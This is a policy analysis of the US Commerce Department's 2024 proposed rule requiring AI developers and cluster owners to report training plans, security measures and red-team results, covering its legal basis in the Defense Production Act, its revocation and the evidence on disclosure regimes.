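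Whether a company had to send a notice depended only on computing power, but the questions concerned dual-use foundation models, which the rule defined partly by their dangerous abilities. A company that trained a very large video generator would therefore have to send a notice, but might then answer most of the questions by explaining that it had no such model. The rule did not specify who would decide whether a model met the definition. In practice, the company would judge first, and BIS could challenge that judgement through its clarification questions.

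The order also required owners of computing clusters to report the existence, location and total computing power of each cluster. MIRI noticed that none of the four subjects explicitly covered this, and proposed a fifth on the location, capabilities, use and security of clusters. One of its suggested questions was how an operator would shut a cluster down in an emergency. MIRI cited a fire at a French data centre where turning off the electricity took three hours because the building had no universal cut-off.

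The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) noted that open-source developers sometimes work together informally and across borders, so it can be unclear who "owns" or "possesses" the weights. The think tank feared that the paperwork would discourage volunteers. This concern seems overstated at a threshold of 10^26 operations, because a training run of that size costs well over tens of millions of dollars, and BIS could question the organisation that paid for it. But once a developer publishes the weights, anyone may have a copy, so it makes little sense to ask who possesses them.

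### Results of tests, but no duty to test

A company had to report how its models had performed in any red-team tests it had run, but it did not have to run any. In the preamble, BIS limited its request to testing "that the company has conducted" on four dangers: making biological weapons easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire and use; finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities; using software or tools to influence real or virtual events; and self-replication. If a company had run no such tests, officials would at least have learned that.

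METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, noticed that these four dangers appeared only in the preamble. Its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) proposed adding them to the regulatory text, but still only for tests that a developer had run. METR also suggested that the rule refer to measures that "improve safety" rather than "improve performance on these red-team tests", because if a test measures how well a model helps to develop biological weapons, better performance means a more dangerous model.

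METR listed tests whose results BIS could request in future surveys. One compares how well people plan a biological weapon with and without a model's help. Another, Cybench, consists of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. Such a list would make companies' results easier to compare, but demanding every result would in effect require companies to run the tests.

Chaudhry wanted companies to report more detail about the tests they did run, including raw data and unusual results. In his example, 100 biologists test a model and find that it helps them, on average, 10% more than other methods would, but ten find a 20% improvement and another ten find none. A report that gave only the average would hide the ten most worrying results, which matter most for biological weapons because a single attack could be catastrophic. Chaudhry also proposed anonymous profiles of the testers, with their expertise,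 experience and conflicts of interest. These would have helped BIS judge a finding of no danger, which means little if the testers knew no biology.

### Quarterly or yearly reports?

BIS said a quarterly schedule would give the government the timely information it needed about the safety and security of large models and clusters, and that regular dates would make it easier for companies to plan their reports.

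CCIA and SIIA thought reports every six or twelve months would be enough. CCIA also wanted 60 days instead of 30 to answer questions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) recommended yearly reports. MIRI and the Center for AI Policy supported the quarterly schedule. MIRI thought reporting less often than every six months would be insufficient, and suggested tying the interval to the typical length of a large training run and shortening it if AI began to speed up AI research.

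The six-month planning horizon weakens the case for yearly reports. If companies had reported only on 15 April, a run planned for November would have fallen outside the horizon, and BIS would not have learned of it until the following April. Half-yearly reports would have covered every run planned well in advance, but would have doubled the longest possible delay in reporting an unplanned run, from three months to six.

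### How much work it would take

BIS estimated that companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the survey. If 15 companies responded, the top of its range of zero to 15, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or 83 hours a quarter. That is about two weeks of full-time work for one person to describe the company's training plans, security and test results, and to answer any follow-up questions.

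CCIA, SIIA and the Chamber all called the estimate too low, but none offered another figure. The Chamber said a company would need help from the teams that manage its computers, build and test its models, forecast customers' demand for computing and handle legal questions. Their objection is plausible, particularly for the first report, but the Center for AI Policy was also right that the cost would be minimal compared with that of building large models or running clusters. Even at ten times BIS's estimate and an assumed $300 an hour, a company would spend about $1 million a year. The greater burden would probably be on the time of the few specialists who understand the models and their tests.

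The three business groups also asked whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported, which the regulatory text did not make clear. BIS had partly answered this in the preamble, where it promised that a company with no additions, updates or changes could send a simple notice saying so. Companies that had completed the January 2024 survey would not have to repeat their answers.

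### Keeping the reports secret

Under the general survey regulations, the Defense Production Act's confidentiality rule covers every answer, and the Under Secretary who heads BIS decides on any exception. Anyone convicted of wilfully leaking the information faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

CCIA and the Chamber wanted BIS to exempt the reports from the Freedom of Information Act, and SIIA asked whether it would. An explicit promise might have reassured companies but probably would have changed little else, because the act already exempts records that certain other statutes keep confidential.

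Theft was a more serious worry, because the rule required companies to send their notices to an ordinary email address. Even a short notice could be valuable to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service, since it would reveal a company's training plans for the next six months. SIIA warned against sending an encrypted attachment in one email and its password in another, because an intruder who got into the inbox would have both. It suggested a secure portal like the one the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, uses to collect statements from software makers. METR proposed that BIS publish an encryption key, and the Center for AI Policy recommended an encrypted file-sharing platform. BIS had left itself free to choose a safer method for the detailed answers and had asked for advice on collecting and storing them.

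Too much secrecy could also make the reports less useful. MIRI proposed three levels of protection. The strictest would cover secret training methods, the location of model weights and cybersecurity details. The middle level would cover test results, which BIS could share with selected agencies, such as the government's AI Safety Institute. The lightest would cover general information that posed little risk. IAPS also asked for clear criteria on when BIS should pass safety information to others. Such criteria would have mattered because BIS would hold the reports, while much of the government's expertise in testing models was elsewhere.

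### Refusing to answer, or answering falsely

If a company did not answer, BIS could issue a subpoena, a formal legal demand for the information. If the company ignored the subpoena, the government could ask a federal court to order it to comply. The penalties come from the section of the U.S. Code titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. A court can punish disobedience of its order as contempt. Anyone who willfully fails to comply with the regulations can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. The law firm Arnold & Porter read these penalties as covering missed quarterly notices as well as unanswered questions.

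Congress raised the maximum fine from $1,000 to $10,000 in 1992. Even that is trivial for a company that can afford a reportable training run, so the threat of prison for individuals and the power of the courts would have mattered more. Confidentiality agreements did not excuse a company from answering, so a cloud company could not cite its contract with a customer. BIS could exempt a business less than a year old. That would be an odd reason to excuse a well-funded AI start-up, though it may be reasonable in an ordinary industry survey.

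A false or misleading answer would have been harder to deal with, because the rule included no routine inspections. Palisade Research, Chaudhry and IAPS all proposed a way for employees to report to BIS independently of their employers. Palisade also wanted officials to interview staff from several teams each quarter, and Chaudhry proposed a national register of large collections of AI chips, which BIS could compare with companies' reports. These measures would have made false reports riskier, but the scheme would no longer have relied only on self-reporting.

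The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market advocacy group, wanted BIS to withdraw the rule. It objected to indefinite reporting, red tape and the risk to companies' secrets, and argued that the Defense Production Act did not justify the rule's requirements.

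## What gave the Commerce Department the power to demand reports?

The power came from section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950, soon after the Korean War began, to help the government turn industry towards military needs. A president cannot create duties for private companies merely by signing an order. In 1952, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills, even in wartime. Most of E.O. 14110 instructed federal agencies, but the reporting duties fell on private companies, so President Biden had to point to a power that the Constitution or Congress had granted, according to Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, a law firm's note to its clients.

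### An old power to ask questions

*The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) summarises the DPA's three main parts. Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and various other powers, including those in section 705.

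Under section 705, the president may obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Officials can require reports, make companies keep records, inspect their books, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. The information must be necessary or appropriate for administering or enforcing the Act, but the president may decide what qualifies. According to notes in the U.S. Code (2017), Congress added a sentence in 2003 confirming that the power covers studies of whether the country's "industrial base", meaning the companies that make what the military needs, can support the national defence.

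BIS sends out the questionnaires using a presidential power. President Barack Obama delegated that power to the Commerce Department in Executive Order 13603 of March 2012, and the department passed it on to BIS.

BIS normally uses this authority to survey particular industries at the request of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, NASA and other agencies. It asks companies about their employees, suppliers, finances, production and research, partly to find out where the country is losing the ability to make something. In November 2026 the government announced that BIS and the Department of War would survey about 500 manufacturers on what holds back 3D printing in defence production, Newsroom America reported.

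BIS planned to collect the AI reports as part of this survey programme. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody can be punished for ignoring a federal questionnaire that lacks a valid approval number from the White House budget office. The programme already had a number, which BIS intended to use for the AI reports.

### How BIS connected AI to national defence

It was not enough for BIS to show that advanced AI might be dangerous. It had to connect its questions to the purposes of the DPA. In the Federal Register, it did so in six steps:

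1. Defence manufacturers already use AI. It makes aircraft, tanks and missile launchers more accurate and manoeuvrable, helps satellites and radar separate signals from noise, and speeds up the response to cyberattacks.
2. Dual-use foundation models could improve these products further. Other countries are working to build such models into their own defences, so American manufacturers will need them to remain competitive.
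3. The government must therefore know how many companies are developing these models, or have the hardware to do so. It can then decide whether to stimulate development.
4. It must know how the companies have tested their models, because an unreliable model in military equipment could injure or kill people.
5. It must know how well the companies guard their models, because an enemy could disable or manipulate one that the military relies on.
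6. It must know what dangerous abilities the companies have found, because foreign adversaries or terrorists could use the models too, and the defence industry has to prepare for that.

Any careful buyer would ask BIS's questions about supply, reliability and security. A government that buys jet engines, for example, wants to know how many companies can make them, how often they fail and whether someone could sabotage them. The questions about dangerous abilities were harder to justify, because a model could help a terrorist even if no defence company used it. BIS wrote that the answers would show whether the defence industry needed investment to counteract such abilities. This connection to defence is weaker, but it is the basis for the questions about biological weapons and self-replication, which matter most for public safety.

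### Was the Act only about production?

Critics argued that Congress wrote the DPA to get things made, and that Biden was using it to regulate safety. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, supports this view with the Act's history. Truman and Eisenhower used it to prioritise defence contracts and expand industry, Ford to speed up the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, and Carter to fund research into synthetic fuels. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Trump and Biden used it to speed up vaccine production. In each case the government wanted to increase supply, whereas AI was not in short supply.

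Mehra acknowledges that section 705 is worded broadly, but she argues that it limits the president to the Act's own purposes because the information must help to administer the Act. She cites *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, an appeals court case about an order that President Bill Clinton issued under a procurement law. In her reading, the court required a clear "nexus", or connection, between the order and the law's purposes, even though the law gave the president wide discretion.

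The best argument that the Defense Production Act allows the government to demand reports without first showing a shortage is a sentence Congress added in 2003, which covers studies of what an industry can do for national defence. One use of such a study is to find out whether there is a shortage. The Act's definition of national defence has also expanded well beyond weapons to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

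Much of Mehra's criticism concerns other aims of E.O. 14110, such as preventing discrimination and labelling AI-generated content, which appear in the order's general statements of purpose and policy. The reporting section refers to national defence and critical infrastructure, and BIS later supplied much of the connection that Mehra found missing. She also thought courts would probably defer to an order that made AI companies disclose security weaknesses to guard against foreign adversaries. A judge could therefore have upheld the questions about security and reliability while rejecting some about dangerous abilities.

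### Could a survey go on indefinitely?

The proposed quarterly reports had no end date, so they look more like permanent supervision than an ordinary industry survey, which ends when companies have answered it.

Section 705 sets no limit on how often the government may ask. It refers to "reports" in the plural and allows the president to require them by regulation. BIS argued that it needed an "ongoing assessment" because the technology was advancing quickly. A single survey of AI developers would indeed have gone out of date within months.

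The Commerce Department already uses the DPA to collect information every year from arms exporters about "offsets", the side deals that foreign buyers demand, such as building a factory in the buyer's country. But Congress specifically required an annual report on offsets and never asked for one on AI models, so this precedent helps BIS less than it might seem to. BIS could have strengthened its position by giving the AI reports an end date and justifying any renewal.

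### Did Congress have to mention AI?

Under the "major questions doctrine", courts hesitate to find that Congress gave the executive branch a power of great economic or political significance unless the law says so clearly. The Supreme Court relied on it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a case about power plants. Mehra argues that the doctrine could apply to E.O. 14110 because compliance might be expensive and delay products. She also notes that state legislators introduced 694 AI bills in 2024, which suggests that AI policy is a major political question.

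The importance of AI does not by itself make a reporting requirement a major question. BIS estimated that reporting would take little work for the few large companies affected, and none of them had to wait for approval before releasing a model. Section 705 also explicitly gives the power to require reports, so BIS did not have to rely on an obscure phrase. The order only required companies to report the results of tests they had run, although Mehra describes it as imposing testing requirements too. A major questions objection would have been far more serious if BIS had claimed that the DPA allowed it to license models.

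Mehra also points out that courts give presidents more freedom on national security. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), for instance, the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on entry to the United States under a broadly worded immigration law. That freedom would have helped BIS defend questions about foreign spies more than questions about safety in general.

### Free speech and trade secrets

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. A week before BIS published the proposed rule, a federal appeals court held in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. An AI developer might have raised a similar objection to being required to explain its safety objectives or judge how dangerous its model was.

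BIS had two good answers. It mostly wanted facts, such as who held a model's weights and how the model had scored in a test, and it would have kept them confidential. The California reports, by contrast, were public and dealt with politically contested judgements. BIS would have had a weaker case if it had asked companies for opinions, such as whether a competitor should pause development.

Trade secrets raise a different constitutional problem, because the government must pay for property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may have to pay when an agency reveals trade secrets that the law had promised to keep confidential. The ruling does not prevent an agency from collecting trade secrets, but it does give the agency another reason to respect the confidentiality rule in section 705.

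No court ruled on any of these objections before the scheme ended, so it remains unsettled whether section 705 covers regular reports from AI developers.

### Why the government asked only for reports

The choice of section 705 largely explains why the federal scheme went no further than reporting. The section was already in force, so Biden did not have to wait for Congress, and BIS sent out its first survey within three months of the order. But the section allows officials to obtain information, not to make a company run a test, repair a weakness or delay a release. A company could be punished for hiding from BIS a test result showing that its model could help terrorists make a biological weapon, but section 705 provided no penalty for releasing the model.

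BIS did not use all the power it had. Section 705 would have allowed it to inspect data centres and question employees under oath, so the lack of routine inspections was a policy choice. One could argue that a model is "property" that officials may inspect by testing it themselves, but BIS did not make this argument, and a court might well have found that it read the word too broadly.

Other parts of the DPA give the government more coercive powers. In 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The Institute for Law & AI thought he probably had Title I in mind, and called this an enormous escalation from Biden's requests for information. It added that Biden's earlier use of the Act made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the DPA did not cover AI at all, although particular demands could still be unlawful. Title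 I is mainly a power over contracts and supplies, so a general licensing requirement for AI models would need a new law.

Mehra suggests that a president could use the DPA to make developers evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses of AI, such as cyberattacks on defence networks. That would be a testing requirement, so it would need a basis in the Act other than section 705.

Acting without Congress was quick, but it made the scheme easy to end. No statute required AI developers to report, so the next president could withdraw the instruction by signing an order. If BIS had finished its rule, the Commerce Department would have had to repeal it formally, although officials could have stopped sending questions in the meantime. Only Congress could have repealed a statutory reporting duty.

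### Could the government use the power again?

As of 5 December 2026, the Commerce Department can demand reports under the Defense Production Act, but most of the Act is due to expire on 11 December. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950.

The Act lapsed after 30 September 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) records that Congress extended it in November to 30 January 2026. In December the annual defence bill extended it to 30 September 2026. A temporary spending law then moved the date to 11 December. President Trump signed it on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

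Another extension of the DPA seems likely. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported on 3 December that Senate leaders were preparing to combine the next temporary spending law with the annual defence bill. In the past 13 months, Congress has renewed the DPA through both kinds of bill.

The effect of another lapse in the Act on section 705 is less clear. Under the U.S. Code, the president may use the section while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", but Congress did not include section 705 among the few sections it exempted from the expiry date. One plausible reading is that officials could use the extra two years to finish enquiries about the period when the Act was in force, but not to start a new reporting scheme.

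Congress is considering a longer renewal. The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 would extend the DPA to September 2031, raise the maximum fine for withholding information from $10,000 to $100,000, and set up a subcommittee of officials to study emerging technologies, including AI. If it passes, companies will find it harder to argue that AI has nothing to do with the DPA. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but the Senate had no matching bill as of August.

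Some critics want Congress to restrict the Act instead. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* argues that Congress should consider reforms before renewing the Act, given its use for AI. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy.

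Trump has continued to use the DPA. In September 2026 he amended only the energy delegations in Obama's 2012 order (*Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments*, 2026), and in October he invoked the Act to increase oil production (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026). The delegation to the Commerce Department is still in place, so BIS could send AI developers another survey without a new law or executive order. It would probably have to propose a new rule to require quarterly reports, and a company that objected could finally ask a court to decide what section 705 allows.

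## What was collected before 2025, and what did revocation end?

The government is known to have demanded reports from AI developers only once, in a mandatory survey that BIS sent on 26 January 2024. Companies answered it, but officials have not published the answers, named the companies or described any findings.

### The January 2024 survey

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports, and BIS sent the survey two days before the deadline. At a Hoover Institution event that week, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said companies would have to tell the department "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety data, according to *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*.

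A survey collects answers at one point in time, whereas "every time" suggests a continuing duty. BIS later called this one a "pilot survey", and there is no public sign that it sent another. A company that answered in early 2024 and decided that summer to train a much larger model may have had no form on which to report it. The order called for information on an ongoing basis, and the proposed rule would have set a schedule for reporting it.

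Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, described a more ambitious purpose in an interview in Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade magazine. He said the government wanted to know that AI systems were safe before their release, and that companies needed "to meet that bar". But the survey did not require models to meet any safety standard. Companies had committed to certain categories of safety tests, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology had yet to write a common standard for them. Two companies could both report that they had tested a model's hacking skills when they had run very different tests.

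BIS chose the recipients and has not published a list of them. Two days after the survey went out, SiliconANGLE (2024) predicted that the new requirement would give the government access to sensitive programmes at companies including OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services. None of the three is known to have confirmed that it received or answered the survey.

The survey may also have missed some of the companies the order covered. BIS mentioned only model developers when it described the recipients in the Federal Register, but the order also covered owners of large computing clusters, including cloud companies that only rented out their machines. It is unclear whether any such company received questions. BIS also has not said whether it sent the separate survey it planned for biological models.

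### What officials said about the answers

The fullest official account of what companies reported is one sentence in the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). According to that sentence, developers of the most powerful systems had notified the department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and the large computing clusters they owned. It omits how companies protected their model weights, which the order also required them to report, though this may only be for brevity.

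BIS's estimate that zero to 15 companies exceeded its thresholds is hard to reconcile with this account. BIS published the estimate more than seven months after the survey, and complete answers should have let it give a much narrower range. The lower bound of zero is especially odd because the department said seven weeks later that companies had reported clusters capable of training powerful models. BIS may have kept the range wide to protect confidential answers, or it may have been unsure from the answers which clusters qualified.

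The proposed rule is the only visible product of the survey, and in it BIS did not mention anything it had learned from the survey. BIS cited public web pages from companies such as Shield AI, Northrop Grumman and Nvidia to show that military manufacturers used AI, and it relied on Epoch AI's public analysis for the size of existing models.

Several important facts therefore remain unknown:

- how many companies answered, and whether any refused or gave incomplete answers
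- whether any company reported a dangerous capability or a serious security weakness
- whether the AI Safety Institute, the part of the Commerce Department with the most expertise in testing models, saw the results
- whether any official made a decision because of them.

The confidentiality rule in the Defense Production Act explains why officials did not discuss individual companies. It is a weaker explanation for the lack of any overall findings. BIS could perhaps have said how many respondents had tested whether their models could help with biological weapons, although with so few companies even a total might have revealed something about one of them. The rule still protects the answers, because it comes from the Act and not from the order Trump revoked.

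### Why the quarterly rule never took effect

Comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024, 101 days before the change of administration. In that time BIS had to settle the disputes over deadlines, confidentiality and legal authority and get a final text through White House review, but it did not finish. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), based on a copy from 15 November, still lists the rule as a proposal. On his first day in office, Trump told agencies not to issue any new rule until an official he had appointed had reviewed it.

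BIS does not appear to have formally withdrawn the proposal. No withdrawal notice is known in the Federal Register, and no record of a withdrawal is known in the Unified Agenda, the government's twice-yearly list of rules in preparation. The *Regulatory Reform Report*, a federal list of regulatory and deregulatory actions completed in fiscal year 2025, contains only one BIS item, a revision of firearms licences. FR Tracker, a site that follows federal rules, showed no matching final rule in February 2026.

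This evidence is weak because the federal list covers only actions that count under Trump's deregulation programme, and a tracking site can miss a notice. Still, the most likely explanation is that BIS stopped work on the rule. A proposed rule doesn't bind companies, and BIS can abandon it without repealing it. Proposed rules also have no expiry date, but BIS could hardly finish this one as written, because it cites E.O. 14110 as part of its authority.

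### Two orders in four days

Trump revoked E.O. 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records this as the end of the reporting requirements. The new order cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. In its opening section, Trump criticised diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy but gave no reason specific to AI.

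Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, gave the reasons for the revocation on 23 January. It made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy and called for systems free of ideological bias. It also directed senior White House officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, and to grant any available exemptions in the meantime. Whether the review dealt with the BIS survey or the proposed rule is not public.

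The revocation ended the president's instruction to require reports, the order's definitions, and its temporary computing thresholds. BIS kept its power to send surveys under the Defense Production Act. It was unclear whether any company with outstanding answers to the January 2024 survey still had to send them, and there is no sign that BIS asked for them.

### The arguments over revocation

In a fact sheet published with the second order, the White House argued that Biden's order had placed unnecessary burdens on companies that developed or used AI, and that these burdens would stifle innovation and threaten American leadership. This criticism covered the whole order, most of which did not concern reporting. Trump could have kept section 4.2 and revoked the rest, so the reporting duty has to be judged separately.

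The burden argument is weak as a complaint about reporting alone, because BIS expected the rule to cover only a few large companies. Critics could reply that the number would rise, and BIS also expected it to as AI advanced. The agency was counting on raising the threshold later to limit the growth, but it had not committed to doing so.

The burden of paperwork is also not enough to show that reporting harmed innovation, because no company had to wait for approval. A stronger argument is that a company that reports a dangerous capability gives officials a reason to propose restrictions, so it may look less hard for such capabilities. This is a real risk, although officials can also learn about dangers from published research or an accident, and may then regulate more hastily.

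Competition with China is a reason both for and against the reporting requirement. American companies would have spent time on reports that their Chinese rivals did not have to write, and spies might have stolen the reports. But BIS also asked how companies guarded their model weights, which officials who want to preserve an American lead have good reason to know. On balance, competition with China is a stronger argument for protecting the reports better than for ending them.

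The most serious objection to the survey was overreach, at least for the questions with the weakest link to defence production. Critics made much the same complaint about the survey as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made about the AI Safety Institute when he renamed it in June 2025. He called the change a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

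A Senate Commerce Committee document takes the charge further, arguing that large AI companies were influencing the Biden administration. It cites, among other examples, a report that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was paying the salaries of fellows in AI posts at several agencies, including the Commerce Department. But the reporting duty applied only to the largest developers and cluster owners, whereas rules shaped by large companies would be expected to hurt their smaller rivals. The technology industry's trade groups had also asked BIS for fewer reports and narrower questions.

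Some supporters of reporting thought the proposed scheme asked for too little information. The Future of Life Institute's *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* calls the quarterly reports "a good first step" but warns that a snapshot has limited use without more context. This criticism suggests that revocation lost less than it might seem, although a first survey could have led to better questions.

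Some companies later changed their minds about Biden's approach. In June 2026, after the Trump administration proposed a system for vetting AI models, PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some in the industry were yearning for Biden-style regulation.

### Two measures often confused with the reporting rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a year after the Commerce Department proposed a rule for cloud companies. Both rules concerned powerful chips and large AI models and are easy to mistake for the reporting rule.

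| | Reporting rule | AI Diffusion Rule | Cloud proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 11 September 2024, as a proposal | 15 January 2025, as a binding rule | 29 January 2024, as a proposal |
| Who had to act | American developers and cluster owners | Exporters of advanced chips and certain model weights | American cloud companies and their foreign resellers |
| What they had to do | Report their own models and clusters | Obtain export licences | Identify foreign customers and report their large training runs |
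| Outcome | Never final, apparently abandoned | Never enforced, formally reversed in November 2026 | No final version known |

#### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Diffusion Rule would have introduced a worldwide licence requirement for certain advanced chips and the first export controls on model weights, according to *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. An American company could still have trained a model and released it to American customers without a licence, but would have needed one to send controlled chips or weights to many destinations abroad.

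The two rules are easy to confuse because BIS wrote both and used the same figure, 10^26 operations, to help decide which model weights to control. The Diffusion Rule also affected cloud companies. The text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* treats it as a warning sign if a cloud company helps train a model with controlled weights for a customer based in certain countries.

Companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Department of Commerce announced in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would rescind the rule. It argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler told enforcement staff to ignore the rule until BIS could repeal it formally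 and write a replacement.

The formal repeal took another 18 months. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it two weeks later, Chemical Facility Security News reported in *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). A new rule reversing the Diffusion Rule took effect on 19 November, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026).

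Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November rule restored earlier licence requirements for advanced chips and added new ones for five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil. The long delay shows how much harder it is to remove a finished rule than to abandon a proposal, but an instruction not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had alone made it ineffective immediately.

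#### The cloud proposal

To carry out the order's instruction, the cloud proposal would have required American cloud companies to report when foreign customers trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers* explains that the companies would also have had to verify their foreign customers' identities, much as banks do. (IaaS, or "infrastructure as a service", means renting out computing power.) The reporting rule, by contrast, would have required developers to report on their own work.

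That difference creates a practical problem because a cloud company can measure how much computing power a customer uses but may not know what the customer is training. The proposal covered transactions that "could result" in the training of such a model, and a company could not avoid the duty by deliberately ignoring the signs, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*.

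The department took comments until 29 April 2024 but is not known to have issued a final rule. A copy that AGORA collected in March 2025, two months after the revocation, was still the proposed text. The rule's status since then is unclear.

The revocation removed only part of the proposal's legal basis. Gibson Dunn notes that the duty to report training runs came from E.O. 14110, but that the proposal also implemented E.O. 13984, an order on identifying foreign cloud customers that Trump had signed in the last days of his first term. He did not revoke that order in January 2025, so the department could still pursue the identity checks but would need another basis for the training reports.

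The November 2026 export rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from getting around chip controls by renting computers in third countries. It does not replace the proposed reports, which would have covered customers from any foreign country.

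## What can a government achieve with reports alone?

A report makes an AI model safer only if it leads someone to behave differently. A reader may learn of a danger and act on it, or a developer may take more care because it will have to report honestly.

When a company publishes a bad test result, customers can choose another model, investors can sell their shares, journalists can investigate, and injured people can use the document in court, all without waiting for a regulator. A confidential report reaches only officials, so it works only if they understand it and have some other power to act on it. The 2024 rule relied on confidential reports, and BIS had no power over releases, so any effect on safety would have had to come through another agency, Congress or the companies' own choices.

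### What officials could do with the answers

Advance notice of a large training run gives officials time to arrange a test of the model or warn the people who would have to defend against it. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* proposes that BIS receive reports of dangerous capabilities, sort them and pass them on, so that defenders can prepare before the public learns of a capability. But a defender such as a hospital cannot work out what to repair from the amount of computing in a planned run. The notice mainly helps officials decide when to ask for test results, which must arrive before the release to be of much use.

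Early warning also helps more against some dangers than others. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, point out that defenders can use a new model to find and fix software weaknesses before attackers have access to the model. They think similar preparation would be much harder in biology.

If officials know who holds a model's weights and how the company guards them, they can compare this with intelligence about foreign spies. An agency that learns of a planned theft would know which company to call and which weakness to mention. This depends on BIS sharing the report with security experts, and on the company taking their advice. After a theft, the same information would help officials judge what the thieves can now do. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill of June 2026, would make companies disclose unauthorised access to weights.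 Companies would have to notify the Commerce Department of reportable incidents within seven days of discovery, and the department would have to tell Congress of the gravest threats within 48 hours, PYMNTS reported.

Officials who receive test results from every large developer can see patterns that no single company can. A rise in hacking ability across all the companies' models at once would suggest a general trend, while a jump at one company would give officials a reason to question it. The results aren't comparable if the companies test differently. A model that solves a task 10% of the time in a single attempt will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time. Two companies could therefore truthfully report 10% and 65% for models of equal ability.

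Reports can also provide evidence for later rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a dilemma for lawmakers: acting too early may entrench ineffective rules, and waiting may leave the public exposed. It presents California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence in the meantime. That evidence has to reach the people who write the rules, but BIS has never published even a summary of what it learned from its 2024 survey.

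Finally, a reporting duty can change what a company does before any official reads the report. An executive who has to describe how the company protects its model weights must first find out. If the answer is embarrassing, the company may fix the problem before the deadline. This effect requires a penalty for lying and some chance of getting caught. It is also much stronger for questions a company cannot avoid, such as who has access to the weights, than for questions about the results of tests it can choose not to run.

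### What happened when factories published their pollution

The Toxics Release Inventory is one of the best-studied disclosure laws in the United States. Congress created it in 1986, after a chemical leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories above certain thresholds must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures. The inventory does not limit releases, although other laws do.

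James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the figures were first published, in June 1989. Hamilton measured the loss against the share price that each company's usual relationship to the wider market would have predicted. Journalists were also more likely to write about companies with higher pollution figures. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

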